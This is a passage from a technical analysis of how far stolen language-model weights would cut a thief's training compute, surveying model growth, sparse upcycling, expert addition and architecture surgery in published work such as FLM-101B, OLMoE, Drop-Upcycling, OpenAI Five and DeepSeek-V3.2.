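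That gap matters because the starting model was already heavily trained, at about 2,000 tokens per parameter. Liew and Kato's stacked models also started from heavily trained weights, and they led models trained from scratch early on but later fell behind them. Falcon3-10B trained on another 200 tokens per parameter after it was enlarged. Without a model trained from scratch for comparison, it is unknown whether such a model would have overtaken it by then. In May 2025, after Falcon3, the institute released Falcon-H1, which a Hugging Face listing describes as a family with a hybrid architecture.

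### The arithmetic of growing partway

Bu gives a simple formula for the compute that growth saves. Suppose a run lasts T steps, with B tokens in each step, and the developer enlarges the model at step τ. Then:

compute with growth = 6B(τN_small + (T − τ)N_large)

compute from scratch = 6BTN_large

N_small and N_large are the parameter counts before and after adding layers. A developer who pays for both stages saves a share of (τ/T) × (1 − N_small/N_large). A thief, who doesn't pay for the first stage, saves a share of τ/T.

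If a model starts at a quarter of its final size and grows to full size halfway through training, the first half takes 12.5% of the compute of a full-size run from scratch, and the second half takes 50%. The developer uses 62.5% in total and saves 37.5%. A thief who stole the small model would run only the second half and save 50%.

Both figures assume that the grown model ends up as good as one trained from scratch. If it needs 70% of the full run to catch up instead of 50%, the thief's saving falls to 30%. The thief's formula doesn't include the small model's size, but that size affects how much training the grown model needs to catch up. In the Freiburg experiments, growing a model's width was useful only up to a factor of roughly four. With SOLAR's proportions, where the small model is about two-thirds the size of the large one, a developer who grows the model halfway through the run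 would save only about 17%, while a thief would still save 50%. Modest growth is therefore much more attractive to someone who didn't pay for the starting model.

### FLM-101B and Tele-FLM-1T

Li, Yao and colleagues (2023) at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence took the same approach much further in *FLM-101B*, growing a model in both width and depth. They set themselves a budget of $100,000 and 192 Nvidia A800 chips. They trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 245 billion tokens, grew it to 51 billion parameters and trained it on 40 billion more tokens, then grew it to 101 billion parameters and trained it on a final 27 billion tokens.

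The whole run took 21.54 days. The group estimated that training all 101 billion parameters from the start would have taken 76.74 days for the same number of tokens, so growth saved 72% of the time. The formula, extended to three stages, gives nearly the same result. But this comparison assumes equal tokens, and the group thought a run from scratch at that scale was impractical, so nobody knows how much compute a fresh model would have needed to reach the same quality.

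The scores suggest that it might have needed much less than the estimate. FLM-101B averaged 43.94 on four English benchmarks, while Meta's original 7-billion-parameter Llama averaged 49.72. The FLM group estimated that the two models used about the same total compute (5.3 × 10^22 FLOP for FLM and 5.0 × 10^22 for Llama). The comparison is unfair to FLM because nearly half of its training text was Chinese. Still, FLM-101B scored 28.3 on MMLU, barely above chance. It was trained on about three tokens per parameter overall, which made it far too large for the amount of training it got, and growing it from a smaller model didn't fix that.

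The average score rose at each stage, from 39.19 to 41.79 to 44.41 on a sampled version of the tests, so the larger models retained the smaller models' knowledge. The loss also fell faster after each enlargement. Both results are encouraging, though more training tokens would have improved the model somewhat at any size.

Much of the same team then worked with TeleAI, the research arm of China Telecom. They started from a much better-trained model, described in the *Tele-FLM Technical Report* (2024), and grew it twice. *52B to 1T* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the stages. The compute column uses the usual rule.

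| Parameters | Layers | Main width | Tokens in this stage | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.9 billion | 64 | 8,192 | 2,003 billion | 6.4 × 10^23 |
| 102.3 billion | 80 | 10,240 | 300 billion | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| 1,084 billion | 140 | 20,480 | 15.7 billion | 1.0 × 10^23 |

Their method lets new parts in gradually. Each new layer starts as a copy of a neighbour, and the model multiplies its contribution by a number that rises from 0 to 1 over the first steps after growth:

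output = x + m × f(x)

At m = 0 the model behaves exactly as before, and at m = 1 the new layer is fully active. The new parts of widened layers are phased in the same way.

The team found that the choice of layer to copy strongly affected later training. They measured how much each layer changed its input, which requires only the weights and some text to run through the model. They copied the layers that changed their input least, which were mostly in the middle, and never copied one more than twice. They also kept the learning rate at each new stage within the same order of magnitude as at the end of the previous stage, which avoided the sharp re-warming that causes forgetting.

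The trillion-parameter stage was remarkably short. It used 15.7 billion tokens, or one for every 69 parameters, while the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would have required more than a thousand times as many. The formula gives a 94% saving for the whole project compared with training a trillion-parameter model on all 2.3 trillion tokens, but that figure depends entirely on the assumption that the two models would be equally good.

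The Tele-FLM-1T team wrote that they couldn't afford to train the model from scratch, and that for the same reason they hadn't run a comprehensive benchmark evaluation of it. They reported that the loss didn't diverge after they enlarged the model more than tenfold, and that the model recovered what it had learned in the previous stage. They planned to release the checkpoint so that others could continue the training, nearly all of which remained to be done.

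### Savings measured against a scratch run

Shen's team did train the comparison models. They grew GPT-2-style models to 768 million parameters and recorded how much less compute each needed than a fresh model did to reach the same loss. The savings below already include the cost of the smaller model:

| Growth method | Fresh model trained 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 14,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
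| Layers doubled once | 37.0% | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| Layers doubled twice, in two stages | 30.0% | 14.5% | 10.4% |

They report savings of up to 22%, but the savings shrank with longer training, as they did in the Freiburg runs, and even the longest of these runs had fewer than 10 tokens per parameter. For the same growth factor, adding layers saved more than widening the model.

In their tests, resetting the optimizer's running averages to zero after growth made training very unstable, and restarting the learning-rate schedule also caused instability. A thief would have neither the averages nor the schedule. Training still seems possible without them, since ServiceNow had only Mistral AI's published weights and its model improved anyway, but a thief should expect to spend some compute getting past the instability.

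More recent work is more favourable. In *Efficient Construction of Model Family through Progressive Training Using Model Expansion*, Yano, Takase and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1 billion parameters, then grew it to 2, 4 and 8 billion by widening and deepening it at each step. In their longer-training setting, the four models together took 15.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about 25% less than the 20.4 × 10^21 needed to train them separately. The grown models matched or beat the separately trained ones on most tests.

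Yano's team designed the schedule so that the total of 15.4 × 10^21 equals the compute needed to train the 8-billion-parameter model from scratch. A developer who wanted only the largest model would therefore have saved no compute by growing it, though the result would have been slightly better. A thief who already had the 4-billion-parameter model would have needed only the last stage, which used 240 billion tokens, 25% fewer than the 320 billion used to train from scratch. To check whether the grown models did better only because the earlier stages had shown them extra text, the team limited the 8-billion-parameter model to 320 billion distinct tokens across all stages, and it did about as well.

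Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) found in *From Growing to Looping* that deepening a model during training can improve its reasoning as well as save compute. They added depth step by step by duplicating layers in the middle of the model, using roughly 80% of the compute of a standard run. With their best method, the 1.7-billion-parameter model had the same loss on unseen text as the standard one (1.96) but scored 48.0% against 34.6% on simple reasoning tasks, such as tracking the value of a variable through several assignments. They think duplicated blocks lead a model to refine its answer repeatedly. At 360 million parameters the gain was only 1.5 points, and an alternative way of choosing the layers did worse than the standard model.

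These runs used more than 200 tokens per parameter, so the saving persisted through much longer training than in Shen's experiments. However, Kapl's team grew their models on a planned schedule during training. A thief would duplicate layers in a model already trained at its final size, and might not get the reasoning benefit.

Bu's own results fit least well with the idea that stolen weights are valuable. Bu trained a model with one layer, or with none between the input and output tables, for 80% of the run, then expanded it to full depth in a single step. The final loss was within 0.5% of a full-depth run for a 124-million-parameter model and within 0.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model, at about a fifth of the compute. The learning rate had to stay constant until late in training. With the more common schedule, which declines throughout, a small GPT-2-style model couldn't catch up if it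 grew after about the halfway point.

Starting from six layers worked about as well as starting from one. If that held for frontier models, stolen layers would add little for a thief who wanted a deeper successor, because the thief could get most of the benefit from a tiny model that takes almost no compute to train.

I doubt that Bu's result holds for frontier training. Bu trained on OpenWebText, which is small enough that long runs go through it many times, so the full-depth model could learn in the last fifth of training whatever the tiny one had failed to store. Frontier training involves few such repeats, and a one-layer model can't store what it reads in trillions of tokens. A stolen frontier model has already learned that material.

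### What frontier labs do with growth

Researchers at the largest companies study how to grow models. Bu works at Meta's FAIR laboratory, and two of Kapl's co-authors are at Google. Shen and colleagues mention that DeepMind's 2021 paper on Gopher, its largest language model at the time, included a method for tiling a small model's weights into a larger one. This doesn't show that any company has released a flagship model that it grew from a smaller one.

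The leading US companies say little about how they initialize their models, and they don't publish layer counts or widths, so outsiders can't compare shapes as they can with Kimi K2 and K3. A lab that grows its own models also has to pay to train the small model, which limits the saving, and a failed run at full scale could waste more than growth would have saved. But labs often want several sizes of model anyway, and Yano's method worked best in that situation.

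No one has published the test that matters most for a thief, which is to stack layers onto a finished frontier-scale mixture of experts and compare the result with a model of the same depth trained from scratch. Yano's 8-billion-parameter model is the largest of these grown models to have been compared with one trained from scratch, and K2 is about 130 times as large.

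## Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts: sparse upcycling and its scaling laws

A wider or deeper model uses more compute on every token, roughly in proportion to its size. Sparse upcycling adds parameters with less extra compute, because only a few experts process each token. Several groups have compared it with training from scratch and disagree about how long the old weights stay useful.

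### From one feed-forward block to eight

The recipe in *Sparse Upcycling* needs only a dense model's weights:

1. Copy the attention layers, normalization layers and vocabulary tables unchanged.
2. Copy the feed-forward block into every expert, in half of the layers in the original experiments and in all of them in most later ones.
3. Add a router with random weights to each of these layers.
4. Continue next-token training, usually with a small penalty for sending too many tokens to the same experts.

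Take a dense model with 7 billion parameters, and give every layer eight experts, two of them active per token. If a quarter of the parameters are in attention and the rest in feed-forward blocks, the split that Liew and colleagues use, the arithmetic is:

- Attention: 1.75 billion
- Feed-forward blocks: 5.25 billion
- Stored after upcycling: 1.75 + 8 × 5.25 = 43.75 billion
- Active on each token: 1.75 + 2 × 5.25 = 12.25 billion

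The new model has 6.25 times as many parameters as the dense model and uses 1.75 times as much compute per token. The routers add only about a million weights. All the other new parameters are copies of the dense model's weights, so the new model contains no new knowledge until it is trained further.

Its predictions don't change either. The router gives the two chosen experts weights p and 1 − p, which add up to one. Both experts produce the same output v, so the layer's output is:

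p × v + (1 − p) × v = v

This holds whatever random numbers the router starts with.

### Why identical experts are slow to specialize

The same equation explains the method's main weakness, which is that the experts diverge slowly. The output doesn't depend on p, so the router can't learn from next-token training until the experts differ. At the start, they come to differ only because the random router sends them different tokens, so their updates are similar.

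In *Drop-Upcycling*, Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) upcycled a dense model of 1.5 billion parameters into a mixture with eight experts per layer (8×1.5B). In some runs, the router always chose the same two experts and mostly ignored the rest, so the model stored eight experts but used about as much of its capacity as a dense model would. A different balancing penalty spread the tokens more evenly, but neither the loss nor the test scores improved much, since sending tokens to more experts doesn't help if the experts are nearly identical.

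To fix this, they randomly pick half of the neurons in each copied expert and replace those neurons' weights with random numbers that have the same mean and spread as the originals. Each expert loses a different half, so with two active experts, an original neuron survives in both about a quarter of the time and in neither about a quarter of the time. The model loses some of what it learned, but the experts differ from the first training step.

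Nakamura's team trained the 8×1.5B models on 500 billion tokens each. The dense source had already trained on a trillion. These are average scores on 12 Japanese and English tasks:

| Starting point | Average score |
|---|---|
| Dense source, not converted | 32.5 |
| Mixture trained from scratch | 34.5 |
| Exact copies | 37.4 |
| Copies with random noise added to half the weights | 39.1 |
| Half of each expert replaced (Drop-Upcycling) | 40.3 |
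| Experts entirely random, everything else kept | 38.9 |

Surprisingly, the last row shows that keeping the attention layers and vocabulary tables but discarding every trained feed-forward weight gave 4.4 of the 5.8 points that Drop-Upcycling gained over training from scratch. At least in this test, most of the benefit came from the smaller part of the model. A thief might therefore get much of the benefit of a warm start even if the successor's experts had a completely different shape from the stolen model's feed-forward layers.

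At the largest size, 8×3.7B, Drop-Upcycling scored 44.4 and a mixture trained from scratch scored 40.1. A dense 13-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 44.5. Nakamura's team say their mixture matched it with about a quarter of the training compute, 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP against 7.43 × 10^22. That excludes the 2.70 × 10^22 FLOP used to train the dense source. Including it raises the figure to 63%, so the one-quarter figure applies only when the source model is already available.

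Liew's group tried adding noise or altering part of the weights in preliminary experiments and saw no advantage, so they used exact copies. Short trials may miss such an advantage, though. When Nakamura's team replaced a tenth or a quarter of the neurons, the models looked promising early on, but replacing half did better only later.

### The original result

In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki and colleagues at Google tested the method on T5, a family of text models, and on image classifiers. They gave half of the layers 32 experts each. The upcycled T5 Base and Large models beat their dense counterparts by 1.5 to 2 points on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after extra training equal to 55% and 46% of the original pretraining, respectively. Raising an image model's accuracy by one point took 58% extra training if the model stayed dense and 13% if they upcycled it.

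A mixture of experts trained from scratch caught up with the upcycled one only after using about 120% of the dense model's pretraining compute. Making the dense model deeper by copying layers did worse than upcycling at a similar running time.

The Large and XL runs started from weights that Google had already published, much as a thief would start from stolen weights. Reusing the optimizer's internal state didn't improve the language models, so a thief without it would have lost nothing. The researchers did have an advantage that a thief couldn't expect, because the T5 learning-rate schedule falls slowly and has no fixed end, so they could continue it without raising the rate again.

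### How soon a fresh model catches up

Two developers of mixtures of experts tested both routes in 2024 and found that training from scratch caught up sooner. In *Skywork-MoE*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024), from the Chinese company Kunlun, trained a dense model of 0.3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, saving checkpoints at 100 billion tokens and at the end. They then trained eight-expert mixtures from random weights and from each checkpoint.

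With 100 billion new tokens, the fresh mixture matched the one upcycled from the earlier checkpoint, and both beat the one upcycled from the finished model. Wei's team blamed this last mixture's poor result on a learning rate kept at its final low value. With 300 billion new tokens, the fresh mixture beat every upcycled one, including a version with a learning rate four times higher. The models whose experts stayed most alike had the highest loss.

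Wei's team drew a rule of thumb from this, treating the source model's compute as already spent. Upcycling is better if the new run will use far less compute than the source model's training did, and training from scratch is better if it will use at least twice as much. For their own product they chose upcycling, and turned their 13-billion-parameter dense model into a mixture of experts with 146 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active.

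*OLMoE* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, upcycled OLMo-1B, which had trained on 2 trillion tokens, into a mixture with eight experts and trained it on another 610 billion tokens. An equivalent mixture trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens.

They planned to train their final model on 5 trillion tokens, ten times that point, so they started from scratch. They also wanted to change the design. A developer might add a new normalization step to an old model's attention layers, but can't change the random initialization that the old model was trained from.

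The table compares these crossovers with the compute used to train each source model. The OLMoE share is based on an assumed 1.75 times the dense model's compute per token, and the Skywork share is based on GPU time.

| Study | Dense source | New training before scratch caught up | Share of the source's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Upcycling* | T5 Base | – | about 120% |
| Wei and colleagues | 0.3 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens or fewer | at most 67% |
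| *OLMoE* | 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | about 500 billion tokens | about 44% |
| Nakamura and colleagues, 8×3.7B | 3.7 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | more than 500 billion tokens | more than 73% |

All four studies support upcycling for short runs, and a more recent one fits the pattern. In a test in *DivMoE* (2026), a mixture trained from scratch ended with a training loss of 1.95 after 150 billion tokens, while the upcycled mixture had already reached 1.94 after 50 billion. But the upcycled mixture's lead in loss shrank from 1.12 at the start to 0.30 at the end.

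The disagreement is about longer runs, where the method of copying probably matters. The OLMoE and Skywork tests started with experts that were exact copies, while the model that kept its lead had partly random experts. Nobody has compared Drop-Upcycling with a randomly initialized model over several trillion tokens. Ai2 still trains its mixture-of-experts models from scratch, and Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) give the OLMoE result as the reason in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*.

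### A formula for the crossover

Liew and colleagues tried to explain the conflicting results with a scaling law. They upcycled dense models of up to 1 billion parameters after different amounts of training and fitted the results to this formula:

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + B/N^β + E

D₁ is the number of tokens that the dense source trained on, D₂ the number after upcycling, and N the number of parameters in the source. The term α₃ ln D₁ is the new part. It makes the loss fall more slowly with new tokens when the source has trained for longer, probably because the experts are already close to a good solution and have little reason to move apart. For mixtures with eight experts and two active, the fitted formulas are:

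- Upcycled: L = 16.3 × D₁^(−0.043) × D₂^(−0.085 + 0.0008 ln D₁) + 8.53/N^0.112 + 0.165
- From scratch: L = 32.0/D^0.161 + 7.05/N^0.080 + 0.165

The upcycled model starts with a lower loss, but when its source has trained on 2 trillion tokens, the exponent on its new tokens is only about −0.06, compared with −0.161 for a fresh model. The fresh model therefore learns much faster and eventually catches up.

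The paper's own crossover, D\*, is the point where a fresh mixture trained on D\* tokens matches an upcycled one whose source trained on D\* tokens and which then trained on D\* more. The researchers approximate it as:

D\* ≈ 4 × n^(−0.7 + 0.04 ln n) billion tokens

Here n is the size of the dense source model in billions of parameters. The crossover is 4 billion tokens for 8×1B and 1.2 billion for 8×7B, where the exponent is about −0.62. Both are far below the trillions of tokens that developers use, and the crossover comes earlier for larger models.

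D\* doesn't quite answer a thief's question, because it assumes that the source and the upcycled model train on equal numbers of tokens. A stolen model would probably arrive with trillions of tokens behind it. The full formulas can handle that case. For a 7-billion-parameter source trained on 2 trillion tokens, like Meta's Llama 2, they give these losses:

| New tokens | Upcycled | From scratch |
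|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1.985 | 2.100 |
| 100 billion | 1.831 | 1.857 |
| 400 billion | 1.749 | 1.748 |
| 1 trillion | 1.698 | 1.689 |

The fresh model catches up after about 400 billion new tokens. Training on that many tokens takes 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP, about 35% of the 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP used to train the source model, which is close to the OLMoE result.

The thief can also use the dense model as it is. Liew's formula for dense models gives it a loss of 1.78, and the upcycled model needs about 230 billion new tokens to reach that. On these numbers, upcycling beats both the dense model and a mixture trained from scratch only between roughly 230 and 390 billion new tokens, and by less than 0.01 in loss.

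That window is too narrow to trust. When the researchers checked the fitted law's predictions, they were off by about 0.015 on average. If the gap between the two formulas were wrong by that much, the crossover could come at 160 billion tokens or never. The example also goes well beyond the experiments, which used dense models a seventh of this size and at most a few hundred billion tokens. It applies only to exact copies.

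Liew's group conclude that as the source gets larger and better trained, upcycling gets less efficient, meaning it brings less benefit relative to the compute used. But in their formula, a better-trained source still gives a lower loss after any realistic number of new tokens. If the 7-billion-parameter source had trained on 100 billion tokens instead of 2 trillion, the model trained from scratch would catch up after about 20 billion new tokens instead of 400 billion.

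So heavy pretraining doesn't make a stolen dense model a worse source for upcycling, but very little of that training carries over. After 250 billion new tokens, the upcycled model in the example is as good as a fresh one trained on about 270 billion, so the stolen model's 2 trillion tokens of pretraining would save the thief only about 20 billion.

### Upcycling in production and by outsiders

Alibaba's international commerce division has used upcycling for a full-length pretraining run. In *Marco-MoE*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) upcycled Alibaba's dense model Qwen3-0.6B into mixtures with 8 billion and 17.3 billion parameters. The larger one has 256 small experts per layer and uses eight on each token, so only 0.86 billion parameters are active.

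Jiang's team cut each dense feed-forward block into four slices, copied the slices to make 256 experts, and applied Drop-Upcycling. The dense block adds its slices together, while a router takes a weighted average of the experts' outputs, so unscaled copies would make the output about four times too small. To roughly restore its original size, they multiplied each of an expert's three weight matrices by the cube root of four, about 1.59. This reduced the sudden jumps in loss during training.

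They then trained the models on 5.1 trillion tokens in 29 languages. In a test on 100 billion tokens, the upcycled model learned much faster than one trained from scratch. The production run was 50 times as long, and if models trained from scratch catch up as quickly as they did in the OLMoE test, the head start would have disappeared after the first tenth of the run. The final models outperformed models with 3 to 14 times as many active parameters, but that doesn't show how much the old weights contributed.

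Qwen3-0.6B is also a model that anyone can download. A thief who wanted to upcycle a small dense model wouldn't need to steal one.

The engineering isn't a serious obstacle either, since Nvidia's widely used training library, Megatron Core, has upcycling built in, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). It can split each block in half, make two copies of each half, and copy the router's random weights in the same pattern. The router then always picks one copy of each half, so the mixture starts with the same output as the dense model and uses about the same compute per token.

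People who didn't train a model can upcycle its weights too, as critics accuse Huawei of doing with Alibaba's. But *Sparse Upcycling: Inference Inefficient Finetuning*, a 2024 paper from a group other than Google's, notes that it is hard for them to apply results from the model owners' experiments, because they lack the original training data and the learning rate has already been lowered.

Upcycling can lose its advantage when data is scarce. *SPRI* (2026) reports that, in tests without large-scale pretraining data, every earlier upcycling method did worse than fine-tuning the dense model. A thief with a small dataset and a small budget would do better to leave the model dense.

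### Adding experts to a mixture that already exists

Leading open models such as Kimi K2 and its successors are already mixtures of experts. A thief who took one wouldn't need to upcycle it, and could instead add more experts. There is little published evidence on how well adding experts works, and none for a trillion-parameter model.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft Research Asia, report the most relevant experiments in *Beyond Sunk Costs*. They start from a fully trained mixture of experts and double both the number of experts and the number active on each token. Each new expert is a copy of an old one with a little random noise added, about 1% of the normal spread of the weights. They copy the router's weights in the same way.

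This is far less disruption than upcycling needs, because the router can already distinguish between the experts. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter mixture, copies with this small amount of noise added scored about 1% better than exact copies, though the loss was about the same. Starting the new experts from random weights did much worse. So for a stolen mixture, unlike a dense model, the trained experts seem well worth keeping.

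Wang's team also tested a larger mixture with 17 billion parameters, 2.1 billion of them active. After training it on about 600 billion tokens, they doubled its layers to make a 35-billion-parameter model and trained that on another 300 billion. They then doubled the number of experts to make a 70-billion-parameter model and trained it on a final 100 billion. The final model averaged 64.17 across several benchmarks. A model trained from scratch with the same compute as the two growth stages scored about 58.

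By the usual rule, the first growth stage alone took about as much compute as the original 17-billion-parameter model, so the old weights still helped after a fairly large amount of further training. They came from a heavily trained model, at nearly 300 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 475 for K2. But the comparison combines extra layers with extra experts, so it doesn't show how much the experts contributed. When Wang's team tried the two separately, adding layers generally gave better scores than adding experts.

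In the same study, Wang's team varied how long the source model had trained before they doubled its layers, then gave every grown model the same extra compute. Longer source training generally gave better results. A model trained from scratch scored 38.8, while models grown from sources with 8,000 and 88,000 steps of training scored 42.1 and 49.0. The gains shrank once the source's learning rate had started to fall, and the last checkpoint was slightly worse than the one before it. The team recommends growing from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate starts to fall, which someone who stole the model may not have.

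The extra compute in this test was only about a fifth of what the best source model had used, and warm starts nearly always beat training from scratch in runs that short. When the researchers fixed the total compute instead, growing the model worked about as well as training from scratch. It did worse when they grew the model very late, leaving little compute for the larger one.

Bu found little difference between repeating the whole stack and repeating each layer in place, but in Wang's experiments, repeating each layer in place was better once the source model had trained past the compute-optimal point. In a well-trained model, the weights get steadily larger from the early layers to the late ones, so stacking two copies creates a sudden drop in the middle that further training has to correct.

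A developer can also add experts without making more of them active. In *EMO*, Jin, Shi and colleagues (2026) started with eight experts per layer and doubled the number four times to 128, keeping eight active throughout. After 1.92 trillion tokens, the loss was 1.017, compared with 0.994 for a model that had 128 experts from the start and 1.065 for one that stayed at 64.

Both routes used the same number of operations because the number of active experts never changed. Growth still saved 10% of GPU time because a large pool of experts slows training in ways that FLOPs don't measure, such as moving tokens between machines. Jin's team found that, with 4 billion active parameters, each training step took 1.72 times as long with 128 experts as with eight. Someone who upcycles a stolen model would face the same overhead.

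Someone who stole the 64-expert version just before the last doubling would have needed only the final 29% of the tokens to finish with a loss 0.023 higher than the full-sized model's. The method also resets the optimizer's state at each growth step, so a thief wouldn't need it. However, Jin's team made each change while the learning rate was still at its peak, and they haven't shown that a finished model would grow equally well.

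Smaller additions are also possible. According to a note in *Reversible Foundations* (2026), Grove MoE expanded Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was already a mixture of experts, to 33 billion parameters. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) added experts for particular subjects, one at a time, after pretraining. Only the new expert and the router needed training. Replacing the code expert with a better-trained one raised code scores by 16.5 points and left scores in other subjects almost unchanged. A thief could use this method to improve a stolen model in one area with much less compute than a second pretraining run, but the rest of the model would not improve.

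## Changing a trained model's design or starting again: OpenAI Five, Marin 32B and DeepSeek-V3.2

A warm-started model inherits design choices that the original developer made before training, such as the type of attention, the vocabulary and the shape of the experts. These choices limit the new model only if nobody can change them cheaply. Developers have published several attempts to do so. The longest attempt involved OpenAI Five, a game-playing system that OpenAI modified repeatedly during training and then compared with a fresh run.

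### Surgery on OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the system's training, which ran from June 2018 to April 2019. It used reinforcement learning, with the system playing mostly against its own latest version. On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, in a best-of-three match.

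During those ten months, Valve released new versions of Dota 2, and the researchers changed the network and added heroes, items and inputs. Training again from random weights after every change would have taken too long, so they edited the trained weights to fit the new set-up and continued training. They did this more than twenty times and called it surgery.

Where possible, the OpenAI Five team tried to change the network's design without changing the function it computed. To widen an ordinary layer, they gave each new neuron random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The next layer then received the same signals as before, while the random weights kept the new neurons from being identical. When they added an input, they gave it a weight of zero. A neuron that had computed 0.6a − 0.2b then computed 0.6a − 0.2b + 0c, so c had no effect until training changed its weight.

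Most of the network's parameters were in a recurrent layer, which feeds its output back in at the next step to retain information about earlier play. Setting the new weights there to zero would have kept the new units identical forever, and random weights of the usual size would have disrupted the old units. The researchers instead used small random weights, choosing the largest size that did not noticeably lower the system's skill rating. In August 2018 they doubled this layer, which increased the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters.

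OpenAI introduced new rules and actions gradually, raising the share of training games that used them from none to all. It learned the value of this from a failure. When OpenAI gave the system control of "buyback", which revives a dead hero for a price, the system used it worse than the hand-written rule had. The system then adapted its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback.

The optimizer's running averages also had to adjust to the new shapes. The researchers set the learning rate to zero for several hours after each surgery so the averages could settle before any weights changed. Someone who stole the weights without the optimizer state could do the same.

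Removing parts was harder, because deleting parameters usually changes what the network computes. The researchers therefore left obsolete inputs in place and fixed them at constant values. One leftover was a set of 128 numbers from an abandoned experiment. A team member found by accident that setting them to zero made the system win about 55% of its games against the unmodified version, an improvement that months of training had not produced. Random changes to the same numbers always made the system worse.

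### Rerun

After the championship match, the researchers trained a second system, Rerun, from random weights. From the start, it used the final version of the game, the final network and a simplified schedule of settings.

OpenAI Five had used about 770 petaFLOP/s-days of compute (6.7 × 10^22 FLOP) by the time it beat Team OG. A petaFLOP/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day. Rerun used about 150 petaFLOP/s-days (1.3 × 10^22 FLOP) and took two months instead of ten. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the researchers stopped training it.

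These figures count only the computing that updated the weights, which was about 30% of the cost. Most of the rest went to playing the games. The researchers counted both runs the same way, so the ratio of about one to five is more reliable than either total.

Berner and colleagues still thought surgery had been worthwhile. They roughly estimated that training from scratch after each of the twenty major changes would have taken 40 months. Surgery also let them move to a new version of the game eight days before the match. But the modified system levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun, which was trained from scratch, and they saw little need for surgery when the final set-up is known in advance. They could not have started with Rerun, because its settings came from the lessons of the first run.

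OpenAI Five's final code and settings would have been more useful to a thief than its weights. The weights took 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP to train, but a thief with the code and settings could have trained a much better system with a fifth of that compute.

However, the experiment didn't test continuing to train OpenAI Five's weights under Rerun's cleaner settings, an option that a thief who had both the weights and the settings would consider. It also doesn't show why the older system levelled off. The cause could be the leftover parts, habits from earlier versions of the game, lost plasticity, or the many settings that the researchers tried and dropped along the way.

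Starting fresh had a drawback too. One item, the Divine Rapier, drops when its owner dies, so the enemy can pick it up. When the researchers made it available from the beginning of a fresh run, the system's skill could start to fall. The original run included the item only after five months, and the system learned to use it without trouble.

Lock-in is probably weaker for language models. A system that plays against itself generates its own training data, so a bad habit affects what it learns from next. Next-token training uses text that people wrote, which does not change with the model's mistakes. Changes to Dota 2 also made some old experience wrong, whereas most text from two years ago is still useful.

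### Replacing attention in DeepSeek-V3.2

In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. The Chinese company DeepSeek wanted to reduce these comparisons in its V3 family of mixture-of-experts models, which have 671 billion parameters each, 37 billion of them active per token. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the company added a new mechanism, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, to a model it had already trained.

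A small new component called an indexer gives every earlier token a rough score. Full attention then covers only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, which is about one in 64 in a text of 128,000 tokens. The indexer still scores every earlier token, but each score takes far less computing than full attention does.

DeepSeek started from a base checkpoint of its previous model, V3.1-Terminus, and trained it in two stages:

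1. It froze the whole model except the indexer, and kept full attention switched on. The indexer learned to reproduce the model's own attention scores, added up over all the attention heads. This took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens.
2. It switched on the selection of 2,048 tokens and trained all the weights, so that the model could adapt to seeing less. This took 15,000 steps and 943.7 billion tokens. The learning rate was very low, at 0.0000073.

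During the second stage, the indexer kept learning only from the attention scores and the rest of the model only from next-token prediction.

The original V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), so replacing the attention took about 6% as many. By the usual rule, the replacement used 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 3.3 × 10^24 for V3. Its true share of V3's compute is somewhat higher, because the rule underestimates the compute for very long sequences.

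The new model performed about as well as the old one. DeepSeek saw no substantial loss on its own tests of short and long texts. After identical post-training, the two versions had nearly the same rating on ChatbotArena, where people vote between anonymous answers. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, the new model scored four points higher.

This change made the model cheaper to run on long texts but did not make it more capable. The savings would still be useful to someone who stole the model, because reinforcement learning on long tasks requires the model to generate a lot of text.

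The old weights also influenced the new design, which is a mild kind of lock-in. V3 uses "latent" attention, which stores earlier tokens in a compressed form. DeepSeek introduced it in V2 and covers it again in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek built sparse attention on top of this compressed form so that it could continue training from the existing checkpoint.

Someone who stole the model could copy most of the procedure. The stolen model would supply the indexer's training targets, and DeepSeek has published the code for the new attention. The thief would lack the training data, which DeepSeek matched to the long texts it had used for the previous model.

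### Repairing Marin 32B in mid-run

Marin, a laboratory that publishes its code, data and experiments, changed a different part of attention because its training run was failing. Its retrospective describes training a dense 32-billion-parameter model in the style of Meta's Llama 3. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) dates the first persistent loss spikes to around step 70,000. By step 80,000, after 2.7 trillion tokens, the team could no longer suppress them.

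The Marin team first tried fixes that left the architecture alone. Limiting the size of the updates and skipping the most extreme ones reduced the loss spikes but did not stop them. Rebuilding the optimizer's state from the last good checkpoint helped for a few thousand steps. When the team replaced the AdamW optimizer with Muon, the loss looked good for a while but then rose uncontrollably.

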